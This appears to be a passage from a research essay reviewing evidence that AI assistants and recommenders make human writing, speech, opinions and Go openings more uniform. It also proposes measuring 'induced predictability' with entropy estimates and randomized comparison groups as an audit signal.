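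Agreeable assistants may also make users more predictable by making them more certain. Someone who is sure of a view will probably give the same answer each time they are asked, while someone who is unsure may not. If so, each user could become more predictable while users' opinions remain different from one another. Rathje and colleagues measured how certain people felt, but not how well anybody could predict their answers.

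Opinions can become more extreme without spreading farther apart. If supporters and opponents of gun control both move away from the middle, the gap between them widens. But if everyone in a group already supports it, moving from, for example, 4 and 4.5 on a five-point scale to 4.5 and 4.75 makes them both more extreme and more alike. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who use assistants to write political posts. The assistant tends to affirm shared views when like-minded people reply to one another, but it may soften disagreement between opponents by accommodating part of the other side's view.

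Not every experiment finds that agreement strengthens opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was told either to strengthen or to weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 succeeded in weakening people's confidence, with an effect that lasted up to 21 days, but not in strengthening it.

Rathje and colleagues tested newer models and mostly different issues, which may explain why their result differed. But the conflicting results make it hard to say whether an assistant without special instructions pushes its users' opinions apart or leaves them mostly unchanged.

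It's clearer that a chatbot's design can affect polarization. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter that instructed GPT-4o to encourage more moderate views about US support for Ukraine. This reduced the polarization of opinions compared with a version that confirmed people's views, and a weaker effect remained a month later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots made Americans' feelings about the two parties less polarized by posing as members of the user's own party who disagreed with the user, or as members of the other party who agreed. People also came to see the parties' positions as closer together, which can happen even if nobody's own position changes.

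## Records of writing, speech and play before and after AI

Experiments with assistants last from minutes to weeks, and the participants usually know researchers are studying them. Archives of stories, news articles, scientific papers and games cover many years and record what people wrote or played for their own reasons. Researchers can use these archives to compare what people produced before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

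The main weakness of these comparisons is that archives mix assisted and unassisted work, so they can become more uniform even if what people produce without AI hasn't changed. Suppose a fifth of the writers on a website start running their stories through a chatbot, which reduces the variance in style among those stories by 35%. If the average style stays the same, variance across the whole site falls by 7%.

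An archive can also hide convergence. If the chatbot's stories differ on average from the rest, this adds variance. In this example, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation between the two averages would cancel the 7% drop.

### Less varied writing on three websites

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 880,000 texts. For the before-and-after comparison, Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts. They scored each text for writing complexity and calculated how much the scores varied each month from January 2018 on. The Patch data end in November 2023 and the rest in November 2024.

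After ChatGPT's release, variance fell on all three sites. On Reddit, it had shown no clear trend before the release and then declined steadily. On arXiv, it had already been falling for years and fell nearly three times as fast afterward, so some of the later decline would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

On Patch, variance had been rising slightly before it dropped sharply at ChatGPT's release and then declined a little further. The sharp drop is hard to explain by AI alone, because people needed time to adopt ChatGPT. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in what they covered, could also have caused it.

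Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months improved predictions of variance based on earlier variance alone. They estimated that share with Binoculars, a program that flags text that a language model can predict unusually well. Including the AI share improved the predictions for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch (p = 0.11). They suggest that editorial standards may have limited AI's influence there.

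The result for Patch is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because the test could easily have missed a real relationship. It took 20 earlier months into account, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from some 50 months of data. The Reddit result has a similar problem, with about 40 coefficients estimated from some 60 months.

Better causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers had three models rewrite 2,000 Reddit stories and arXiv abstracts written before ChatGPT. The experiment produced the 21–50% reduction in variance mentioned earlier. Llama 3 had the largest effect, halving the variance of Reddit stories when it rephrased them. But when the researchers asked it to fix the syntax and grammar of arXiv abstracts, variance rose by 23%, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Models can therefore produce the kind of decline seen in the archives,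 but the size of the effect depends on the model and the request.

### Texts that reveal less about their authors

Texts that a model has polished reveal less about their authors. To measure this, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer personal characteristics from texts by people whose characteristics they knew, then applied the classifiers to language models' rewrites of those texts. The table shows the classifiers' average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

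| Characteristic | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

On the rewritten texts, the classifiers did barely better than chance at inferring age. For the other characteristics, they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over random guessing. The rewriting also biased their guesses, making authors seem older, less empathetic, and more likely to be male and to be Democrats.

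The drop in accuracy may overstate how much information the rewriting removed. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so they relied on clues as they appear in people's own writing. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might pick up other clues and recover some of the lost accuracy.

Losing these clues protects writers from unwanted profiling. But *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release about the study, notes that language-based assessments could become less reliable in fields such as mental healthcare and recruitment.

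### More varied words, less varied ideas

Moon and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. Sentences within an essay were closer in meaning, and so were essays by different applicants.

For example, one applicant might describe an "arduous" cross-country season and another a "labyrinthine" robotics project, and both might conclude that setbacks build resilience. Their essays would make the same point in mostly different words.

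Moon and colleagues predicted this split before they analyzed the data. They also ran three controlled experiments, with some participants drawn from the same applicant pool, and found that using AI caused the same split. This makes it much more likely that AI contributed to the change in the real essays. In people's own writing, more varied words tend to go with more varied ideas, but in text by language models that link is weaker or reversed.

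Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative. Even when they considered many essays together, the varied wording raised their ratings more than the narrower range of ideas lowered them. Admissions officers might therefore read hundreds of applications without noticing that the ideas had become more alike.

Scientific papers show a similar increase in word variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14,262 papers from every year of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. It compared papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, because CHI 2024 was the first whose authors could have written with ChatGPT. The later papers used longer words and were harder to read, but their vocabulary was 19% more varied on one standard measure. Sentence lengths varied about as much as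 before.

Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI papers did not become homogenized. But their measures capture variety within each paper, not differences between papers, and the application essays show that writing can become more alike even as its vocabulary becomes richer.

One of their other measures does compare papers. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from the same year and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, slightly higher from 2021 to 2025, at 0.42% to 0.45%, and back to 0.39% in 2026. The increase began three years before authors could have used ChatGPT and ended when they were probably using AI most. This is fairly good evidence that AI has not made CHI papers share more phrases, but it doesn't show whether their ideas have become more alike.

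Boilerplate text in archives can also produce false trends. When Kosch and colleagues first analyzed CHI papers, the phrases shared most often in 2020 came from the publisher's permission notice. The notice appeared in 20 of 25 papers sampled from that year, but in only 6% of the papers from 2019. Until they removed it, shared phrasing seemed to have declined in recent years.

### The same favorite words in many languages

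Researchers can also track words that language models overuse. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) identified such words by giving GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and comparing its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

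Juzek then checked how often news sites used each language's 20 most overused words. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Words that the model used about as often as people do became 4.5% less frequent on average. In ten languages with data back to 2012, a selection of overused words became much more common only after 2022.

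The change varied widely between languages. The 20 words became 89% more common in Romanian and 71% more common in German, but 33% less common in Persian and 30% less common in Japanese. Such large decreases suggest that things other than AI can strongly affect these figures. The mix of news sites in the archive changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this without knowing each sentence's source.

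Even if AI caused the whole increase, writers wouldn't necessarily have become more alike. Suppose the share of writers who use "delve" rises from 1% to 10%. If two writers are picked at random, the chance that only one of them uses the word rises from about 2% to 18%. By that measure, their vocabularies have become less alike, and the chance would keep rising until half of all writers used the word. A measure that counts only shared words would show more likeness, because the share of pairs in which both writers use "delve" would rise from 0.01% to 1%. Juzek likewise cautions that the findings don't mean languages are becoming more similar overall.

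### What people ask chatbots about

Archives of essays and news may include text written with a chatbot's help, while records of chatbot conversations show what users themselves typed or pasted in. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used such records in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to look for a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the beliefs they have reinforced. They fear this loop could cause "lock-in", where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to change, even if it is false.

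In their mathematical model, users tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said. Everyone's own views thus count twice, and the error grows with every round. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A λ of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

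With 100 users, lock-in requires values only slightly above 0.1 for both kinds of trust. This low threshold depends on the AI trusting each user as much in a large group as in a small one. If the AI instead gives each user a weight of 1/100, the left side equals λ₂, and lock-in happens only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual may decrease as a group grows.

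For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, in which related concepts share a branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, "lineage diversity", depends on the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts:

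diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that two concepts share. If the two have nothing in common, that branch is the whole tree, so T/B is 1. Diversity is 1 if this is true of every pair, 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of about 2,300 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs are completely unrelated and 1% are identical. For identical concepts, T/B is 5.4 million, which raises the average to about 54,000 and lowers diversity from 1 to 0.30. A small increase in the number of people asking about the same thing could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, and they also tried other measures.

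The diversity of messages about values fell over time for people using GPT-4 but rose for people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that could be studied, though the evidence for the last switch was mixed on other measures.

The timing of the switches helps rule out some explanations. Gradual changes, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, shouldn't suddenly alter the trend on a particular day. The website also usually switched some time after OpenAI released the new version, so publicity about the release is a less likely cause.

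Other explanations are possible. A new version may attract different users, or it may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those. A political event at about the same time could lead many people to ask about the same subject. To check whether different users were responsible, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users over time. Their diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

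Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their explanation requires that each new version had learned from people's recent beliefs and then reinforced them, but the data don't show either step. Messages to a chatbot are also often just requests, which may not reflect what the user believes. Someone who asks for an essay defending the death penalty may oppose it, or may need the essay for homework.

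### Words that spread into speech

People can't copy and paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation, so speech gives better evidence than writing that people themselves have changed. An early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that words typical of language models had become more common in talks at machine learning conferences. But speakers may have written those talks with a chatbot and then read them aloud.

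In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for the same words in podcasts, and they later extended their data to April 2026. They kept only conversational episodes that a classifier judged unscripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids. Most archive studies lack a counterfactual baseline like this one, which is called a "synthetic control".

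Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. It appeared in about 30% more education and business episodes than expected, and in slightly fewer sports episodes. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most strongly favors, 28 became more common than expected, although only 13 of the increases were clear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates, they found no such pattern.

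Use of "delve" then fell. By early 2026, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of all kinds of podcasts. In CHI papers, the word became nine times as common between 2022 and 2024 but had returned to its earlier level by 2026. Newer models use the word less, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that people also began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common in podcasts. People seem to drop an AI habit when they recognize it, so AI's lasting influence may come from words that people don't associate with it.

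The podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up these words from a chatbot or from other people who had. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about its choice of words.

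This is clear evidence of carry-over into unassisted speech, although the experiment shows it only over a few minutes. The effect was about as large as people's effect on each other's vocabulary in conversation. As with brainstorming strategies, chatbots may differ from people in the scale of their influence, because millions of people could pick up the same words from one chatbot.

### Professional Go players

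Players of the board game Go have learned from AI for longer than people in most fields. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became available to players the following year. Professionals train with these programs but can't consult them during official games, so records of those games show how they play without assistance.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each game, the researchers found the first move at which the sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in their records. They considered a game that first differed at move 8 more novel than one that first differed at move 12. Over the decades, the first difference tended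 to come later as the number of past games grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

The players' moves also improved. Before AI, moves that departed from all earlier games were on average clearly worse than familiar ones, but afterward the difference almost disappeared. Memorizing the programs' choices can't fully explain the improvement, because players also improved in moves that differed from the program's preferred one and in moves made after an opponent had played unexpectedly. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

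A later study of the same period, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found that players had also become more alike. It examined the standard eight-move sequences that players use in a corner of the board early in the game. From 2003 until AI programs became available in 2017, the four most popular sequences made up 8–13% of those played each year. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen games had the same sequence increased from about 0.5% to 5%.

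These findings are compatible because Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared games from the same year. When many players abandon old openings for the same new ones, their play becomes both more novel and more uniform. One sequence that professionals had almost never used before 2017 soon accounted for 18.7% of the sequences played. An observer can now guess a professional's opening more easily from what other professionals play. Neither study tested whether players had become easier to predict from their own earlier games.

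The convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021, the ten most popular sequences made up 67% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players understand the programs' suggestions better and so can use them more. If so, Go players converge partly because they learn from the programs, whereas someone who pastes in a chatbot's essay may learn nothing.

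AI may not be the only cause. *Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, an analysis of more than 118,000 games, also found a recent decline in the diversity of openings, but this decline happened as the network of players changed from many small groups to a few large ones. Openings had also lost variety during the Cold War, long before any program played well.

The rest of the game can stay complex even when openings converge. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare with a program. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that professionals' games since 2016 have had more unresolved fights that affect one another across the board. This increase began around 2008, when programs were still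 much weaker than professionals, but was largest between 2016 and 2019.

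## Measuring induced predictability as a warning sign

A system that makes people easier to predict than they would otherwise have been may be shaping what they choose. Russell's argument gives a reason to look for this effect, and an auditor could do so without knowing how the software works. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests check whether a training method reveals a hidden incentive, while this check would look for changes in the users.

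Induced predictability is how predictable people are with the system, minus how predictable the same people would have been without it. A rise would be a reason to investigate but would not prove harm, because people also become more predictable when they discover a favorite author or learn to spell.

### The highest possible accuracy

The usual measure of predictability comes from research on people's movements. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues used mobile phone records to estimate how often the best possible method could correctly predict a person's next location. Their average estimate was 93%, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have since applied this measure to web browsing, shopping and recommender systems.

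The method first estimates the entropy of a person's sequence of choices, taking their order into account. It borrows from Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens computer files by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. At each choice in the record, the software finds the shortest run of choices, starting there, that has not occurred earlier. These runs are long if the person keeps repeating old patterns. The estimated entropy is

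S = log₂ n ÷ (average length of the runs)

where n is the number of choices in the record.

If Karl strictly alternates between jazz and rock, the runs in a record of eight plays have lengths of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 2. (When the whole sequence of remaining plays has occurred before, the length is the number of those plays plus one.) The average is 2.75 and log₂ 8 is 3, so the estimate is 3/2.75, or 1.09 bits. The true value is zero, because each play determines the next. The estimate improves as the record grows, falling to 0.36 bits with 64 plays.

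The next step converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy, by solving this equation for Π:

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(M − 1)

M is the number of options, Π is the highest possible accuracy, and H(Π) is the entropy of whether the best guess is right. The right-hand side is the maximum entropy of a choice whose most likely option has probability Π. We don't know whether the person will choose that option or, if they don't, which of the other M − 1 they will choose. The second uncertainty is greatest when those other options are equally likely. A real person's entropy can't exceed this maximum, so the Π that solves the equation is at least as high as the true best accuracy.

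With eight options, an entropy of 2 bits gives a ceiling of about 63%. If the entropy falls to 1 bit, the ceiling rises to about 86%.

The ceiling can be far above what anyone could achieve. If Ruth divides her plays evenly and at random among four of a service's eight genres, her entropy is 2 bits and the ceiling is 63%, but the best possible guess is right only 25% of the time. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) proves that the best possible accuracy also has a floor of 1 divided by 2 to the power S, which is 25% at 2 bits and 50% at 1 bit.

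At 2 bits the best accuracy is between 25% and 63%, and at 1 bit it is between 50% and 86%. Because these ranges overlap, entropy can fall while guessing gets harder. Suppose a listener gives 63% of her plays to jazz and divides the rest equally among seven other genres, then switches to an even, random mix of jazz and rock. Her entropy drops from 2 bits to 1, but the best guess is now right 50% of the time instead of 63%.

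### Errors in the estimate

The ceiling also depends on M, and on a large platform it's unclear whether M should cover the whole catalog, the items on the screen or the items a user has tried before. At an entropy of 2 bits, changing M from 8 to 1,000 raises the ceiling from 63% to 86%, as much as halving the entropy would.

Xu, Ding and Li demonstrated the problem with simulated users whose true predictability stayed the same as the number of items grew. The ceiling still rose far above the true value, while an estimate based on the floor hardly changed. They also ranked 11 real datasets by predictability and compared the rankings with how well actual recommenders did on each dataset. The ranking based on the floor matched recommender performance slightly better than the one based on the ceiling (a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.86), though 11 datasets are too few for that difference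 to mean much.

The ceiling is least informative for people who are hard to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) generated sequences for which the best possible accuracy was 20%. The standard method overestimated this by 261%, which would put the ceiling at about 72%. The researchers reduced the error to 2% by accounting for the relative popularity of the top ten items.

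That correction worked less well on real shopping data. On two of four datasets, existing recommenders reached accuracies of about 22.5%, above the corrected limits of 18.5% and 18.1%, so those limits were not true upper bounds. One possible reason is that recommenders also learn from other shoppers, whereas the entropy estimate uses only regularities within each person's own sequence.

Errors in the entropy estimate add to these problems. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, found that some researchers had used natural logarithms in the Lempel–Ziv formula and base-2 logarithms in the equation for Π. This makes the entropy estimate about 31% too low. In encounter records for 22 people at a Bucharest university, the mistake raised the average ceiling from 39% to 63%. Both the 2023 paper and the 2025 review still print the formula with a natural logarithm, although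 their calculations may be correct.

Lempel–Ziv estimates can also miss patterns linking choices far apart in time, such as a listener's habit of returning to the same album every December. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the predictability limit calculated from them therefore can't serve as an upper bound for long records of movement. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) also reports that the estimate does not converge to the true entropy of such records.

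Short records are a more common problem. In the tests by Xu, Yu and colleagues, the standard ceiling stabilized only after about 2,000 choices in simple sequences and 8,000 in more complex ones. But users in the Last.fm data that Xu, Ding and Li used had an average of 46 recorded interactions. If an auditor compared Karl's first eight plays with his first 64, Karl would seem to have become much more predictable, even though his habit never changed. The before and after records must therefore be equally long.

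The result also depends on what counts as a choice. Much of the 93% figure for people's movements comes from their staying where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) reports that the ceiling fell to about 71% when researchers predicted only where people would go next. Similarly, if a music service counts tracks that start automatically as the listener's choices, it is partly measuring how well it can predict its own selections.

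### A test with a fixed predictor

A more direct approach is to try to predict people's choices and count how often the prediction is right. To find out whether a system has made its users more predictable, researchers could randomly give some new users the system and others a version without recommendations. They would test both groups at the start and again after, say, six months. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

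| Group | Correct predictions at the start | Correct predictions after six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Without the system | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

The induced predictability is 7 percentage points. The other 5 points would have appeared anyway.

The prediction method has to stay the same throughout the study. Otherwise researchers could mistake improvements in the software for people becoming more predictable, which was the problem with the Netflix figures. The method could be as basic as taking a person's last 100 choices and predicting whatever most often followed their latest one. Since a basic rule will miss complicated habits, it would be better to use several kinds of predictor and keep them all fixed.

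The predictor should use only the person's own past. If it also learned from other people, it might improve just because everyone had started playing the same songs. Researchers would measure that convergence separately, as the average similarity between pairs of users. A recommender that moves people toward hits may raise both predictability and similarity. In most of the datasets that Xu, Ding and Li examined, people who chose popular items were easier to predict than people who chose obscure ones.

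Counting correct guesses can miss smaller changes, so it helps to have the predictor give a probability for each option. The "surprise" of a choice is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor had given that choice. A choice given a 50% probability scores 1 bit, and one given 12.5% scores 3 bits. If Ruth went from playing jazz 50% of the time to 70%, the average surprise would fall, even though the best guess was jazz all along.

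The randomized group without the system provides the counterfactual baseline. Comparing users only with their own past isn't enough, because events can change everyone's predictability at once. Xu, Bi and colleagues describe a study that tracked customers' predictability before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Predictions became less accurate overall. The most predictable customers returned to normal quickly, while the least predictable stayed unstable for a long time. An auditor who started measuring mid-pandemic might have attributed the recovery in predictability to a recommender.

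In the main comparison, all participants should choose without the assistant and from the same menu, so that the test measures what carries over from earlier use and not just the effect of what the system shows.

Writing needs a slightly different version, because some words are easy to guess in anyone's text. Researchers could have a fixed language model predict each word of an unassisted essay twice, once with access to the writer's earlier essays and once without. The reduction in prediction error with the earlier essays would measure how well the writer's past writing predicts her new writing. If her writing merely became more conventional, the error would fall in both cases, and the difference might not grow.

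The Lempel–Ziv estimate, the accuracy ceiling, average surprise and randomized comparison groups are established methods, but combining them to test whether a deployed system is shaping its users is a proposal. Xu, Ding and Li suggest tracking predictability over time, but their aim is to notice when a recommender's task is getting harder. There is also no accepted threshold for how large a rise in predictability should cause concern. A rise of 7 points might be harmless in a music app but alarming in an assistant that people ask for voting advice.

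### False alarms

People can become more predictable because their tastes have settled, which could easily trigger a false alarm. Someone who has just joined a bookstore's website may try many kinds of book before finding out what she likes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Analysis of the Online Rating Systems*, grouped nearly 100,000 people who rated books on Amazon by how many ratings they had given, and measured how evenly each group's ratings were spread over books of different popularity. The ratings were spread more evenly among people who had given a few than among those who had given hardly any, then gradually less evenly among more active raters.

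Lu and colleagues take this to mean that people first explore and later know what they want. But they compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and Amazon was already recommending books during most of the period. A recommender that narrowed its users' choices could have produced the same pattern. Only a comparison group could distinguish between the two explanations.

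Even a comparison group can't remove every false alarm, because a good system may help people learn faster. Suppose a recommender helps Ruth discover in a month that she loves jazz, which would otherwise have taken her a year. A test after six months would show that the system had made her more predictable. If the researchers kept testing until the end of the year, the difference would disappear as the comparison group caught up. A difference that kept growing would be more worrying.

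People can also become predictable by agreeing on a correct answer. If an assistant teaches a class that 7 × 8 is 56, the students' answers will become easier to guess and more alike. A safety test should not penalize this, so researchers can track mistakes as well as predictability, or base the test on questions of taste that have no correct answer.

Offering fewer options can have the same effect without changing anyone. If a listener picks evenly among eight genres and the service removes six of them, the entropy of her choices falls from 3 bits to 1, and the chance of correctly guessing her next choice rises from 12.5% to 50%. She may still be just as open to all eight genres. Removing the six may still be bad for her, but an auditor can detect the removal without modeling her behavior.

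### Missed cases

A system can also change people greatly without making them more predictable. If Ruth goes from an even, random mix of rock and folk to an even, random mix of jazz and classical, every track she plays is different, but the entropy of her genre choices is still 1 bit. Similarly, X's algorithmic feed moved people's views to the right, but that didn't necessarily make anyone's next answer easier to guess.

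Some influence makes people harder to predict, as the shared assistant did to Mona and Theo in Thejaswi and colleagues' equations. Anyone measuring only predictability would count that as an improvement.

To catch these cases, researchers would have to compare what the two groups choose as well as how regularly they choose it. For example, they could check whether people who use the system play more jazz than people who don't. Carroll and colleagues' trust region does something similar in simulation by penalizing shifts away from preferences that the researchers consider safe. But someone then has to decide which shifts are acceptable, and measuring predictability is appealing largely because it avoids that judgment.

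Averages can hide effects too. If half the users become 10 points more predictable and the other half 10 points less, the average doesn't change. The test can also miss indirect effects on people without the system. If the researchers recruit long-time users, it can miss habits that both groups already have. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't affect how predictable its users are.

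### Barrier to exit

A person whose tastes have changed may have trouble getting a recommender to change its recommendations. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, call the effort this takes the "barrier to exit". A high barrier could keep a listener on jazz after they have tired of it, and so make them more predictable than they would otherwise be.

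Their measure uses ratings from the film site MovieLens. For each period and each category, such as thrillers, they multiply every rating by the film's relevance to the category, then add up the results. If a user gives 5 stars to a film with a relevance of 0.8 and 3 stars to one with a relevance of 0.5, the score is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. They then calculate a normal range of two standard deviations above and below the recent average. They count a change in preference when a user's score rises above this range and later falls below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between. If those scores were 6, 5, 5 and 4, the barrier would be 20.

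A higher score is supposed to mean that the user had to do more before the system detected the change. But Rakova and Chowdhury had no data on what MovieLens recommended, so the calculation uses only the user's ratings. Somebody who gradually loses interest in thrillers would get a high score even if she had never seen a recommendation. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that measuring the barrier fully would require knowing what would have happened under different conditions.

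Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test Shoshana Zuboff's theory that technology companies have a commercial incentive to make people's behavior more predictable. After adjusting for how many ratings people gave, he found that the barrier to exit rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the 20 years.

This is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender made it harder for people to change their reading, and Rystrøm says he did not find a "smoking gun". Many other things about Amazon changed over those 20 years, including its customers and the number of books it sold, and the study had no comparison group. The data contain few cases from the early years, so those cases could strongly affect the trend. Ratings are also a small part of what Amazon's recommender learns from, since it probably relies more on what people browse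 and buy.

A deeper problem is that the measure can be calculated only for people who rate many books and whose preferences change, which left about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users. A reader who never moves away from thrillers has no barrier-to-exit value, because her score never falls below the normal range. If a recommender became so restrictive that hardly anyone's preferences changed, the people it had trapped would drop out of the data.

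Researchers could measure the effort more directly by asking randomly chosen users to pretend they had lost interest in jazz, then counting how many tracks each user had to skip before jazz made up less than a tenth of their recommendations. This would test how quickly the software responds, but not whether it had made people want jazz in the first place.

### If developers optimize the measure

A warning measure may stop working once a company has a reason to improve its score. The accuracy ceiling is especially easy to manipulate because it depends on how many options the company counts. For a user with an entropy of 2 bits, the ceiling is 86% with 1,000 options, 63% with eight, and 25% with four. The company could also change what it counts as a choice. Outside auditors would need to set both definitions before seeing any results.

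A company could also change its product to improve the score. Mixing random songs into everybody's recommendations would make their plays harder to predict while the system was on, even if their tastes had narrowed. Tests of unassisted choices would be harder to game this way. But if developers trained a system directly to keep that score low, they would be rewarding it for making people erratic. Someone who reads a chapter of the same novel every night is very predictable, and a system that broke her habit would get a better score.

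For this reason, it's probably better to use the measure to audit systems than to train them. Auditors could also keep their predictors secret and change them between audits, as long as they used the same ones for every group and date within each audit.

Companies may also have reasons to want predictable users. Xu, Bi and colleagues describe a study of online shopping in which personalized recommendations led to significantly more purchases among highly predictable customers, while a model of the whole market worked better for unpredictable ones. This gives some support to Russell's assumption that predictable users are more profitable, though Spotify users who listen to more varied music are more likely to keep their subscriptions, which suggests the opposite. Xu, Ding and Li found that adding training data from predictable users improved a recommender more than adding as much data from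 unpredictable or randomly chosen users. A company that therefore favored data from predictable users might end up with software that serves unusual people worse.

### Who could do the monitoring

Rakova and Chowdhury propose that platforms continuously monitor the barrier to exit for each user and category. When the barrier passed a threshold, the platform would explain to the user what was happening and let her adjust the settings. This would give her some control even if nobody could say whether the system had caused the change.

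Rystrøm suggests that companies could audit themselves, since they have far better data than outsiders. He also warns that they may not report bad results accurately, so somebody would have to verify the audits. Outsiders can create fake accounts and record what a recommender shows them, as researchers have done to study radicalization on YouTube. But a fake account has no tastes for the recommender to change, so this method can't measure induced predictability.

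Some of the necessary tools already exist for commercial purposes. Xu, Bi and colleagues review studies that sort bank customers by how predictable their transactions are and track how that predictability changes over time, so that companies can decide which customers are worth building personalized models for. An auditor could use the same records to calculate whether a system was making its users more predictable, if the company had also kept a randomly chosen group of customers who didn't have the system.
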